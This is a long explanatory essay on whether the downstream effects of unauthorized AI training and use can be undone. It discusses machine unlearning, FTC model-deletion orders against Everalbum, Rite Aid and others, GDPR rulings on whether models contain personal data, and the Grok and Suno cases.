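# Can the downstream effects of unauthorized AI use be undone?

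## What undoing an unauthorized use of AI would require

Unauthorized AI use means training or using an AI system without the permission that law, a contract or an organization's own rules require. The usual remedy is a deletion mandate, a legal or contractual duty to destroy data, outputs or models. Suppose a company trains a face recognition model on several million photos it had no right to use. A police department runs a picture of a suspect through the model and gets a man's name. A judge signs a warrant based on the match, and officers search the man's home and find a gun. Then a regulator orders the company to delete the photos, and the company complies.

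The order affects the photos and little else. The model still recognizes faces, because training has already set the numbers it computes with. If a contractor copied the photos, the contractor still has them. The match is in the police file, the gun is in the evidence room, and the detective knows where the man lives. These are all downstream effects, meaning things that exist or happened because of the unauthorized use. Both parts of the story resemble real cases, which are unconnected to each other. The company Clarifai confirmed in April 2026 that it had deleted about three million photos from a dating site, along with the models it had trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). Police in Cleveland searched a man's home on a warrant whose affidavit concealed a face recognition search, according to *State v. Tolbert*, a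 case page of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL).

Permission can be missing for the data, the user or the purpose. In the example, the company had no right to the data. *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this can happen: the copying itself may be unlawful, a license may limit the data to research, or a website's terms may bar automated collection. A contract can restrict the use of data even without copyright protection. The paper cites a US appeals court that enforced a consumers-only license against a defendant who resold telephone listings, which copyright did not protect.

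A forbidden user is someone who may not use the system, such as a patrol officer in a department that reserves face searches for trained analysts. A forbidden purpose is a use the permission doesn't cover, such as presenting a match as the identification in a sworn affidavit when department rules allow it only as a lead. In cases like these, the training data may be lawful, and an order to delete it would not address the unauthorized use.

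### How training stores data in weights

Face recognition models and chatbots are both neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such a network as layers of connected nodes, where the strength of each connection is a number, its weight. During training a program feeds in examples, measures how wrong the output is, and shifts the weights to make the error smaller. In its simplest form each step is:

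new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The gradient gives, for every weight, how fast the error would grow if that weight went up slightly. One photo can therefore shift a large share of the weights, each by a tiny amount, and the next photos shift the same weights again. The result is a single list of numbers to which all the photos have contributed.

Anyone who knows an average, the count and one of the numbers can take that number back out. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early method that relied on this. It rewrote the learning algorithm so that the model depended on a few sums, from which the developer could subtract the deleted item. An ordinary neural network doesn't allow this, because each training step depends on how all the earlier steps changed the weights. Without one photo, every later step would have come out a little differently.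 Nobody can therefore cleanly find a given training example in the weights and cut it out, which is why *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that deleting information from a model is unlike deleting an entry from a database.

Still, items may not all spread evenly. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. It counted a passage as memorized if the model, given the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), continued with the next 32 exactly. It split the effect of each training step on a passage into three factors: how sensitive the model's error on the passage is to changes in the weights, how far the step shifts the weights, and how closely the direction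 of that shift matches the one that lowers the error. Memorized passages stood out on the third factor, a cosine that is 1 for a perfect match. When the model trained on the passage itself, the cosine averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized passages that occurred more than five times in the data, around 0.25 for rarer memorized ones, and around 0.18 for passages the model had not memorized.

The lower layers were the most involved, and the team could remove the memorization from the finished model by changing a small set of weights. Verbatim recall therefore seems to be concentrated in particular places, at least in these experiments, which used models of up to 6.9 billion weights and 32 passages of each kind. But a model learns more from its data than passages it can recite, and *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reports no consensus on where memorization is located,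 with some evidence for the last layers and other studies finding the relevant neurons throughout the network.

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) defines how much a training item matters without locating it in the model. Its memorization score is the difference between the probability that a model gives the item its assigned label after training on the full dataset and the probability that it does so after training on everything except that item. A photo of a cat labeled "chair" scores high, since no model would call it a chair without having seen that example. An ordinary photo of a cat, among thousands of others, should score close to zero. A face recognition model can therefore depend almost entirely on a collection of photos but hardly at all on any single one, so it is hard to say what one person's deletion request should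 change.

### Models, copies and decisions

*Online Algorithms with Limited Data Retention* (2024) points out that organizations store data, train models on it and base decisions on it. The effects of an unauthorized use can therefore spread into copies, trained models and decisions.

Data from an unauthorized use can affect models beyond the first one trained on it. Developers often fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular job, and the resulting model starts from the old model's weights. In distillation, they train a new model on the outputs of another. The new model never receives the original data, but it can pick up abilities that came from it. In *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) describe a model that learned from unauthorized, machine-written solutions to math problems. If the developer later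 stops it from answering those problems, it may still be better at other hard problems because of the solutions. They call this a derived capability and argue that it may stay only if a model trained without the solutions would also have it.

Datasets, outputs and weights are all files, so they can be copied without any training. A model has open weights if its developer publishes them for anyone to download, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that such models cannot be recalled once released. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary systems. *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019) had already called for deletion that is permanent and deep, meaning that it follows every dependency on the deleted data, but conceded that it is hard to guarantee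 that all copies are gone. Attempting such deletion requires data lineage, a record of where data came from and of every copy, dataset, model and decision made from it. Triantafillou and colleagues recall that when Cao and Yang coined the term "unlearning" in 2015, they had in mind systems that could forget data together with its lineage.

Once a person has acted on a model's output, changing the model does not undo the decision. Bogen and colleagues stress that a model is not the same as the uses people make of its outputs. Destroying the face recognition model would leave the warrant in force. Only someone with authority over the decision can reverse it. Legal remedies include vacatur, in which a court cancels a decision so that it has no legal effect. In criminal cases, a court may also exclude derivative evidence, which police found only because of earlier, unlawfully obtained evidence.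 The prosecution can often save such evidence by showing an independent source, meaning a lawful route to it that did not depend on the unlawful one. None of these remedies can make the detective forget what they have learned.

### What a deletion mandate is for

An order to undo an unauthorized use of AI can aim to stop further use, to remove what the wrongdoer gained, or to restore the earlier state. Regulators have not always distinguished these aims. Since 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, has ordered several companies to destroy models because of how they had built or used them. This is called model deletion, and regulators also call it algorithmic disgorgement, after the legal remedy that takes away wrongful profits. Margot Kaminski's *AI Disgorgement or AI Recalls* (2025), a Jotwell review of two law articles, reports the legal scholar Christina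 Lee's argument that this label covers two remedies that work the same way. Disgorgement proper addresses how a model was made and strips a company of what it gained from tainted data. A recall addresses the harm a system does in use, and can be justified even if nobody did anything wrong in building it.

The most modest aim is to stop further use, and destroying the model achieves this for every copy the company controls. However, Lee points out that many firms may build on one underlying model, so deleting it could hurt customers who did nothing wrong while the wrongdoer is elsewhere in the supply chain.

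The developer's gain is harder to remove. Utsunomiya and colleagues count two kinds of gain, the costs a developer avoided by not paying for the data and the head start it gained over competitors. Deleting the source files removes neither. Deleting the model as well presumably removes more, but not the revenue the company has already earned from it. Deletion can also take too much. According to Kaminski, *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes the FTC's practice as a "no bad bytes" rule, under which some unlawful data is enough to require deleting the whole model. The unlawful data may account for very little of a large language model's value. Wilf-Townsend would have courts consider how much it does account for, then weigh the defendant's culpability, the hardship on each side and the alternatives. Kaminski replies that this would bring back the valuation problem that makes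 deletion attractive. The objection looks strong, because nobody can determine a dataset's contribution to a model by inspecting the weights, and measuring it directly would mean training another model without the data.

Restoring the earlier state is the most demanding way to undo an unauthorized use. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) similarly defined the remedy for models as eliminating both the improperly used data and its effects on any component of the model. Identifying those effects requires choosing a baseline to compare against.

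### The retraining standard

The natural comparison is a counterfactual: what would exist if the use had never happened? Computer scientists have made this precise for models. Machine unlearning is their name for changing a trained model so that chosen training data no longer influences it. Under the retraining standard, a model has forgotten the data if it is indistinguishable from one trained without that data. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so even two honest runs end with different weights. The definition therefore compares probabilities. Let U be the model after unlearning and T a model retrained without the data. For every set S of possible models, a common version requires

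Pr[U in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[T in S] + δ

and the same with U and T exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, no statistical test can tell the two apart. Larger values tolerate more of a trace.

Retraining from scratch meets the standard by construction, but Bogen and colleagues say it is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models. Xue and colleagues describe a cheaper exact method that splits the training data into shards, trains a separate sub-model on each and combines the results. Deleting data from one shard then requires retraining only that shard's sub-model, but the developer has to build the model this way from the start. For existing models that weren't, the alternative to full retraining is to use approximate methods, which adjust the weights to try to get close to T.

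Under this standard, a model loses only the knowledge it gained specifically from the deleted data. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a model that recognizes shapes. Its owner removes two circles and a star from the training data and retrains it. The model still recognizes the circles because it learned from all the others, but it fails on the star because the data held few other stars. Similarly, a face recognition model retrained without a particular man's photo may still match his face. To ensure that a system never produces a certain output, the developer needs suppression, such as a filter, which leaves the data's influence in the weights. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) criticizes the field for treating the retrained model as an unquestioned baseline.

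A larger limitation, at least for the example, is that the standard covers only the model. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, extended the counterfactual to everything around it. They compare a real world, where a person gives data to a collector and later asks for its deletion, with an ideal world where the person stayed silent. Deletion succeeds if both the collector's memory and what everyone else has seen are nearly the same in the two worlds. This goes beyond the EU's data protection law, which they read as requiring deletion of the data but not of what the collector has derived from it. The test is also very strict. A collector that passes the data to anyone can no longer comply, and *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (2022) observes that the test automatically rules out any service that reveals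 some user information as part of its core function. By this measure, if the photos or anything that depends on them have reached the police, the company can no longer undo its use by itself.

Nobody can rerun history in a real case, but four questions about the record help assess whether the use was undone. Did the responsible party delete only the photos, or also the model and the later models? Who confirmed the deletion? A provider's word is weak evidence, since most models run on servers that outsiders cannot inspect, and Xue and colleagues warn that providers may present only the test results that suit them. An outsider can try membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data, but Garg and colleagues note that a dishonest collector could always have kept a secret copy. What had already spread by the time of the order? Did anyone restore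 anything, for instance by withdrawing the warrant or giving the case to a detective who had never seen the match?

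## The FTC's orders to destroy models, from Everalbum to Clarifai

The FTC issued its first order to destroy models in November 2019, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. According to Christina Lee's law article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025), the company had used a Facebook app to collect data on more than 50 million people, even though users were told the app would not collect anything that could identify them. The company had shut down by the time the FTC brought its case, and nobody contested the order.

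The FTC's *Final Order* (2019) gave Cambridge Analytica ten days to destroy the data and anything derived from it even in part, "including any algorithms or equations". The company also had to swear that it had done so and give the FTC the name, address and phone number of everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything made from it. It did not have to ask those people to delete anything. The company was defunct, so the order probably changed little there, but later orders kept much of its wording and its reliance on a sworn statement.

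### Everalbum

Everalbum ran Ever, a free photo storage app that from 2017 could group a user's pictures by the faces in them. The company developed face recognition technology from its users' photos and, according to the FTC's analysis, used it both in the app and in the services it sold to businesses under the name Paravision. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users by suggesting that face recognition would stay off unless they turned it on, when for most users it was on by default and could not be turned off until April 2019. The FTC also alleged that the company had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but had not.

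The settlement became final in May 2021. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to destroy the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. Everalbum had 90 days to destroy its face embeddings, the strings of numbers that a program computes from a face to compare it with others, unless the user had expressly consented to them, and the same 90 days to destroy all "Affected Work Product", meaning "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from Ever users. Consent could therefore exempt an embedding but not a model. The definition set no minimum, so Everalbum would have to destroy a model trained on ten million photos even if only one came from Ever.

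For each deadline, Everalbum had to swear to the FTC in writing, under penalty of perjury, that it had destroyed the material. The FTC could demand records and further sworn reports, and could interview employees who agreed to talk. The order did not provide for an outside expert to search the company's servers or test its models. A false statement exposes the person who signs it to prosecution, but even an honest one is only as reliable as the company's records. An executive can honestly swear that every affected model is gone while a copy remains in a forgotten backup. The company also decides, at least at first, which models count as affected.

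By its own account, Paravision had replaced the old models before the order existed. In August 2020 it announced the end of the app in *Why we are closing the Ever photo storage service*. It acknowledged there that Ever photos had helped train models for both consumers and business customers, and promised to delete all Ever photos, which was more than the FTC later required. In September Paravision released a fourth generation of its software. The company said that this version was not trained on any Ever data and made up to 36% fewer errors in internal tests than the version it had last submitted to NIST, the US standards agency that ranks face recognition systems. Biometric Update's *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous, warns against federal privacy pre-emption* quotes a Paravision representative who said, when the FTC announced the settlement in January 2021, that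 it "reflects a change that has already taken place".

If that is right, the order took away models that the company no longer needed. The 36% figure also suggests that Paravision could do without the Ever photos by then, though it may have found other photos that worked just as well. The company had already won business customers and a high place in the NIST rankings while selling models trained on Ever photos, and the settlement required no payment.

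### The compliance report

The World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, asked the FTC to publish Everalbum's compliance report without waiting for a freedom of information request. The FTC (2021) agreed in a letter to do so, with any trade secrets redacted. The report was later published. Paravision's chief executive had signed it under penalty of perjury on May 5, 2022.

Paravision's report covers the deletion in one sentence, which states that the company "timely submitted written statements to the Commission confirming it deleted the data" that the order covered. Those earlier statements are not attached. The only exhibit is a set of forms in which employees acknowledged receiving the order. The report doesn't give the number of models, the date of their destruction or the method, and it doesn't mention backups.

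The order also does not mention customers' copies. Paravision announced in September 2020 that its new software, like earlier releases, was available as a cloud service and as a development kit that customers build into their own products. Some customers may therefore have had older models running on their own machines. The order did not require Everalbum to contact them, so the public record does not show whether any such copies still exist.

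In the report, Paravision gives more detail about the replacement. It lists three sources of training images: public datasets; its own employees, who consented in writing; and suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area, whose contracts require them to obtain consent. Paravision also states that the technology it sells "was not trained on any Covered Information" from Ever. Covered Information includes photos and face embeddings.

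### Whether a replacement can be free of the old model

The company's assurance is narrower than the order, which covered models *developed* in whole or in part using Ever users' biometric information. Developers can use an old model in several ways to help build a new one without training the new one on any old photos.

The most direct way to carry an old model's influence into a new one is to start training from the old model's weights. Training on new photos then adjusts weights that the old photos had already set, so some of the old influence will normally remain. Developers can also use distillation, which trains the new model to produce the same embeddings as the old one. A less obvious way is to have the old model prepare the new data. Face recognition developers need to know which pictures show the same person, and an existing model can sort millions of pictures quickly. The new model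 then learns from the old one's labels, including some of its mistakes. Finally, engineers can use the old model only as a benchmark, keeping whichever new design beats it.

The retraining standard compares a replacement model with one whose developer never had the Ever photos. That developer would have had no old model to copy, distill or sort pictures with, so a replacement built in any of these ways isn't fully free of the old one. Using the old model only as a yardstick for error rates is a harder case, because so little information passes to the replacement. If that were enough to taint a model, it would be hard to see why the engineers' experience with the Ever photos wouldn't taint it too, and no order could remove that influence without barring them from the field.

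The scope of the order's wording is also debatable. A model that starts from the old weights seems to be "developed in whole or in part using" the Ever photos, since the photos shaped those weights. It is less clear whether the order covers pictures sorted by the old model. The Cambridge Analytica order would have covered them more clearly, because it extended to any *information* that originated in part from the data, as well as to models and algorithms.

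There is no public evidence that Paravision used its old models in any of these ways, apart from the comparison behind the 36% figure. But it released the replacement only about a month after announcing that it would delete the photos, so it must have done much of the development while it still had the old models. The compliance report doesn't cover whether the company used them in that work, and the order didn't require that information.

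### Rite Aid and the companies that received its data

The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, announced in December 2023, concerned a forbidden use of AI rather than forbidden data. According to the FTC, the chain used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. It had built a database of tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality, and the system produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed and searched customers, called the police on them and accused them in front of their families. Lee cites an incident from the complaint in which staff stopped a Black woman after the system matched her to an image of someone described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

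Rite Aid had to delete the photos and videos it had collected while running the system, along with any models or algorithms derived from them. It also had to instruct third parties that had received the images to do the same. Lee says this was the first FTC model deletion order to reach beyond the company that broke the law. She is unsure what would happen if a recipient refused, since the recipients had not signed the settlement. She suggests that a refusal might give the FTC grounds to act against the recipient directly.

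Rite Aid got its technology from two outside vendors. Lee points out that the FTC's order targeted models built *from* Rite Aid's images, if there were any, and that these may not have included the model that made the false matches. A five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance probably did more to protect future customers. Neither measure helped the people whom employees had already searched or thrown out.

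The FTC also included model deletion in settlements with WW (formerly Weight Watchers) in 2022; the education platform Edmodo and the camera maker Ring in 2023; and the software company Avast, the telehealth company Cerebral and the data broker X-Mode in 2024.

### The FTC's authority to order deletion

In the cases Lee covers, which run to 2024, no court has decided whether the FTC can impose this remedy on a company that fights it. Every order was a settlement except the one against Cambridge Analytica, which nobody opposed. Some commentators doubt that the agency has the power, and in 2022 it considered writing the remedy into a regulation.

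The doubt comes partly from a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *AMG Capital Management*, which held that the section of the FTC Act that lets the agency seek injunctions does not let it recover past profits. Kaminski's Jotwell review sets out Daniel Wilf-Townsend's answer. He argues that model deletion isn't really disgorgement, despite the name regulators gave it. It takes no money and governs what the company may do from now on, so a court can order it as an ordinary injunction. The argument is plausible, but if deletion is lawful because it governs future conduct, the FTC would do better to justify it by the harm it prevents than by the gains it takes away.

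Other authorities have also tried to have models destroyed, with mixed results. According to Lee, Texas asked a court in 2022 to make Meta destroy any neural network trained on unlawfully captured face data, but the settlement did not include this. In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator ordered Alipay to destroy a model that rated how likely users were to run short of money, because the company had built it from the data of about 40 million people who had not properly consented. Copyright law also provides for destroying the means of making unlawful copies.

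### Is it fair to destroy the whole model?

Wilf-Townsend directs his "no bad bytes" objection at the phrase "in whole or in part", which means the FTC doesn't have to show that the unlawful data made the model valuable. He thinks "neither the law nor the logic of disgorgement" would support deleting the leading language models.

Lee's article gives the example of an embezzler who takes $100,000 from an employer and buys a property that rises in value to $150,000. The employer may be entitled to the whole property, even though it is worth more than the loss, because the stolen money paid for all of it. Most models are more like a property bought partly with stolen money and partly with the embezzler's own. A court can divide the value of a property, but it can't hand over a share of a model's weights, so enforcing a rule against keeping any gain tends to mean that the company must give up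 the whole model.

Wilf-Townsend's proposed test would probably have allowed deletion in Everalbum's case. How much of the models' value came from the Ever photos is uncertain. But the FTC alleged that the company had broken explicit promises, which counts towards culpability. The hardship was also small because a replacement was already on sale. The last factor is whether a milder remedy, such as fine-tuning, unlearning or an output filter, would be enough. These might have stopped a particular harm but would have left Everalbum with most of what it had built from the photos.

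The test is harder to apply where hardship falls on other people, such as the innocent customers Lee worries about. If a building's owner had installed a door-entry system that ran on one of Paravision's old models, an order covering every copy would have shut it down, although the owner had deceived nobody. The Everalbum order spared such customers by leaving their copies alone, so the unauthorized use could continue in their products. Any order that reaches further down the supply chain will undo more of the unauthorized use but also harm more bystanders.

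Lee's distinction between disgorgement and product recall suggests a way to handle this, because regulators can escalate a recall in steps, from warning labels and minor repairs to a halt in sales and refunds. In a recall of Rite Aid's system, regulators would have examined whether the vendors' software was dangerous in stores, and they could have started with a fix. A recall would have been less useful against Everalbum, whose models may have worked well. The complaint was about where the photos came from, and a warning label or a repair would not have fixed that.

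Supporters of the remedy reply that it deters misuse. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, argued in his *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021) that Everalbum should forfeit "the fruits of its deception". He called this a course correction, because earlier settlements had let Google and Facebook keep technology improved with data they should not have had. He also regretted that Everalbum would pay no penalty. The FTC cannot seek civil penalties for a first offense of this kind, so a company that could also keep its model would have little to lose. Fellow commissioner Rebecca Slaughter called model deletion "innovative and promising". On this view, the severity that troubles Wilf-Townsend is useful, because a company that risks losing a whole model over a few unlawful photos has a strong reason to check where its photos come from.

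The deterrence argument is reasonable in principle, and the difficulty of valuing the data makes it stronger. But the best-known orders are poor evidence that deterrence works. Cambridge Analytica no longer existed, Everalbum had already moved on to a new model, and Rite Aid was in bankruptcy proceedings. The orders may have deterred companies that never came to the FTC's attention, but that would be hard to observe. A deletion order would hurt a company most if it still depended on the model and replacing it would be expensive.

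### Clarifai and the settlement without deletion

The OkCupid case gave the FTC another chance to pursue models trained on improperly shared photos. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, OkCupid's founders had invested in the AI company Clarifai, whose chief executive emailed one of them in September 2014 to ask for large sets of user photos. OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million photos, with demographic and location data, although OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow this. Clarifai paid nothing, and OkCupid set no limits on how it could use the photos and data.

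The FTC opened an investigation after a *New York Times* article in 2019. OkCupid told users who asked that any suggestion it had released their information was false, and the FTC had to go to court to make the company hand over documents. On March 30, 2026, the agency filed its complaint together with a proposed settlement with OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids the two companies to misrepresent how OkCupid handles personal data. It does not require them to delete anything or pay any money. *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Venable, notes that the order also does not require a compliance program or notice to people, as many earlier privacy orders did. The users whose photos went to Clarifai may therefore never hear about it from OkCupid.

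Clarifai was not a defendant, and the FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing, so the settlement could not bind it directly. But the FTC could have asked for a term like the one it had obtained from Rite Aid, requiring OkCupid to instruct Clarifai to delete the photos and everything derived from them.

The FTC's reluctance to order deletion seems to have been deliberate. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that on the day of the OkCupid filing, Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". It adds that the agency had not required deletion in a $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney either. Two settlements are too few to establish a policy, and Meador said all options remained available. He also said a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem".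 A large part of the problem in OkCupid's case was that another company had the photos, which the settlement did not address.

Clarifai says it deleted the models anyway. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company gave two separate assurances. On April 7 it certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data, in a document that Reuters saw. On April 16 it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had never passed the data on to anyone else and that it had also deleted any models trained on the data. As reported, the assurance about the models went to Trahan's office and not to the FTC. Trahan called the deletion a step in the right direction and said that the FTC should never have settled for less. An FTC spokesperson dismissed the whole issue as baseless.

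There is no public evidence that anyone outside Clarifai checked either assurance. The company did not answer when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted and how long they had been in use. By 2026, more than eleven years after the transfer, a face recognition model from 2014 would have been badly out of date, so Clarifai may have lost very little by deleting the early models. It matters more whether the company built later models from the early models' weights or outputs, and whether "models trained on the data" was meant to include those later models.

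Clarifai's statement that it had not shared the data leaves open whether it had shared the models. It sells face recognition and has contracted with the US military, so customers could have received a model without receiving any photos. The Next Web concluded that nobody knows whether the models still exist elsewhere, as licensed copies or in models derived from them. Finding out would require Clarifai's training records and customer contracts, which the settlement gives the FTC no new right to demand.

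## Whether a model contains its training data: Grok, Suno and Anthropic's pirated books

The FTC's orders explicitly covered models, so nobody had to decide whether a model contained the photos it was trained on. Most deletion duties cover data or copies instead. European data protection law requires companies to erase personal data, and copyright law lets courts act against unlawful copies. These duties can apply to a trained model only if the law treats the model as containing the data. Otherwise, the company can delete the source files and keep the model.

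Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure, but only in certain situations, as the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains. It applies, for example, when an organization no longer needs the data, the person has withdrawn consent, or the organization used the data unlawfully. Under Article 19, a company that has erased someone's data must tell every recipient of that data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also name the recipients if the person asks.

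The duty to notify goes further than the Everalbum order, which did not require the company to contact its customers. But a notice does not delete anything by itself, and both articles apply only to personal data. A regulator therefore has to decide whether a model contains personal data before applying either article to it.

### What X agreed to delete

Grok is a family of language models developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it powers a chatbot on his social network X. In July 2024 X changed its settings so that European users had to opt out to keep their data from being used to train Grok, according to the law firm RPC's note *X suspends personal data training of AI chatbot Grok*. In August the Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises X on behalf of the whole EU, went to the Irish High Court. The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024)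 reports that the DPC wanted the court to suspend, restrict or prohibit the use of X users' personal data for training AI. The DPC said X had refused to stop using the data or to delay the next version of Grok. X replied that it had complied with the GDPR throughout and called the proposed orders "draconian".

On August 8, X agreed to stop using the public posts of Europeans that it had processed between May 7 and August 1 to train Grok. On September 4, its Irish company gave the court a permanent undertaking to delete that data and not process it. The company's lawyer said it had already deleted the data. The DPC agreed to end the case, and the judge made no further order.

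The undertaking did not require X to delete any model trained on the posts, which RPC calls a potential loophole. When the news site TechCrunch asked the DPC about this, the regulator did not comment on what Grok had already learned. Marco Scialdone, a lawyer and university professor, had filed a separate complaint demanding that X retrain the model or delete it. X's Irish company gave the undertaking, but xAI developed the models, so the practical effect would depend partly on whether xAI had kept its own copies of the posts.

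The DPC seems to have seen the problem. On the day the case ended, it requested an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national regulators agree on common positions. According to the Law Society Gazette's *DPC welcomes end of AI action against X*, the DPC asked, among other things, to what extent personal data is involved at each stage of a model's training and operation.

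### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR covers information about an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. The DPC had asked whether a finished model always falls outside the definition of personal data. In December 2024, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answered that it does not always do so. Information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters, in a mathematical form that looks nothing like the original, and somebody may still be able to extract it.

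A model designed to supply data about people in its training set can never count as anonymous. The opinion gives the example of a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to mimic that person's voice. For other models, the regulator considers the risk that somebody extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and the risk that somebody obtains such data by querying it, deliberately or by accident. Both risks must be insignificant, taking into account every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The company has to document its claim that the model is anonymous, for example by showing how it limited the personal data it collected or how well the model resists known attacks.

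Suppose a chatbot was trained on millions of posts, and when a user types the first line of one, it returns the rest with the author's name. The model would probably fail, even if it does this for only a few authors. If capable testers can't extract information about anyone from it, the company may have a good case for deleting the posts and keeping the model.

That result is only as reliable as the tests, however, and a better extraction method could overturn it a year later. The opinion also mentions that membership inference may be possible in realistic conditions. This could make the standard hard to meet, since showing that someone's post was in the training data reveals a fact about that person even if the model can't repeat any of it. The EDPB leaves national regulators to judge each case.

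### Using a model after unlawful training

The EDPB then used three scenarios to consider what happens when a company trains on personal data without a legal basis.

In the simplest case, personal data remains in the model and the same company keeps using it. If a regulator orders the company to delete the data, the company must also stop processing it in the model. Without such an order, how the unlawful training affects the company's later use of the data depends on the circumstances. Many companies rely on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires them to weigh their own interests against the rights of the people whose data they use. They must include the unlawful training in that assessment, partly because people may not expect their data to remain in use.

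In the next scenario, a company deploys a model that another company trained unlawfully, again with personal data still inside. The deploying company has to make its own appropriate assessment, which should cover where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. The assessment should be more thorough if the model poses greater risks to the people in the training data. Article 19 may require the developer to notify the deploying company of an erasure. This partly answers Christina Lee's worry about innocent customers, because a customer that checked properly is in a better position than one that ignored a published ruling, although neither can be sure of keeping the model.

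In the last scenario, the most favorable to developers, a company trains a model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anyone deploys it. If operating the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the earlier breach should not affect it. If the model later handles new personal data, the GDPR applies to that data, but the earlier breach should still not count. A face recognition company whose model met the test for anonymity would therefore need a legal basis for scanning new faces, but its unlawful training on old photos would not make those scans unlawful, and it could keep all the accuracy it had gained from the photos.

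The company would not necessarily escape punishment, because regulators can still act on the training itself. The EDPB lists fines, temporary limits on processing, and erasure of the part of a dataset that the company used unlawfully. Where partial erasure is impossible, a regulator may order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. Any such order has to be proportionate, and regulators may consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, the technical and financial feasibility of the measure, and whether the company could fix the problem another way, such as by retraining.

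European regulators can therefore order model deletion, as the FTC did, but the presence of some unlawful data is not enough to justify an order. An order against an anonymous model would be especially hard to defend, since the risk to the people in the training data would by definition be insignificant. National law may be stricter. The opinion notes that Italy's data protection code bars the use of data processed in breach of the rules, but does not discuss whether this would apply to an anonymous model.

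### Where the Grok inquiry stands

The Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry on April 11 of that year into whether X had lawfully processed Europeans' public posts to train Grok. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report*, a law firm's summary of the report that came out in June 2026, still lists it as ongoing, and the DPC does not appear to have announced a decision since. More than two years after X said it had deleted the posts, nobody has ruled on whether the training was lawful or whether Grok is anonymous. (A second Grok inquiry, from February 2026, concerns sexualized images that the model generated.)

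The DPC has meanwhile been trying to stop other training. In November 2026 X confirmed that it had suspended training on information about third parties that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which cites POLITICO. On December 4 the DPC announced in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that several unnamed companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that their AI tools can read.

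If a company had only planned to use the messages, there is nothing to undo. But X had reportedly already used the Grok Bot material in training, and a suspension does not remove what a model has learned from it. Preventing the training in 2024 would presumably have been much easier for the DPC than working out what to do about the trained model now.

### Six songs in Suno's model

Copyright law also raises the question of whether a model contains a copy of a protected work. Suno, an American company, sells a service that turns a short description into a song. GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians in Germany, sued Suno in the Munich regional court over six sample compositions. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article in the journalists' union magazine The Freelance, reports the result, drawing on a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird.

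The court found four infringements. Suno had copied the songs in the United States to train its model, and had reproduced them in Germany through the model's memorization. It had also communicated them to the public by offering the model, and had infringed again through the songs the model produced.

The court based its finding on memorization on the fact that people can get the original songs back out of the model. It compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 recording, which discards some detail and stores the rest as numbers that a program uses to rebuild something close to the original. AI developers often argue that a model holds no copies, only numbers that describe statistical patterns, but an MP3 file also contains only numbers and is still a copy of a song. The court also heard about academic research that had recovered training data from models. In November 2025, the same court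 had reached a similar conclusion in a case that GEMA brought against OpenAI over song lyrics.

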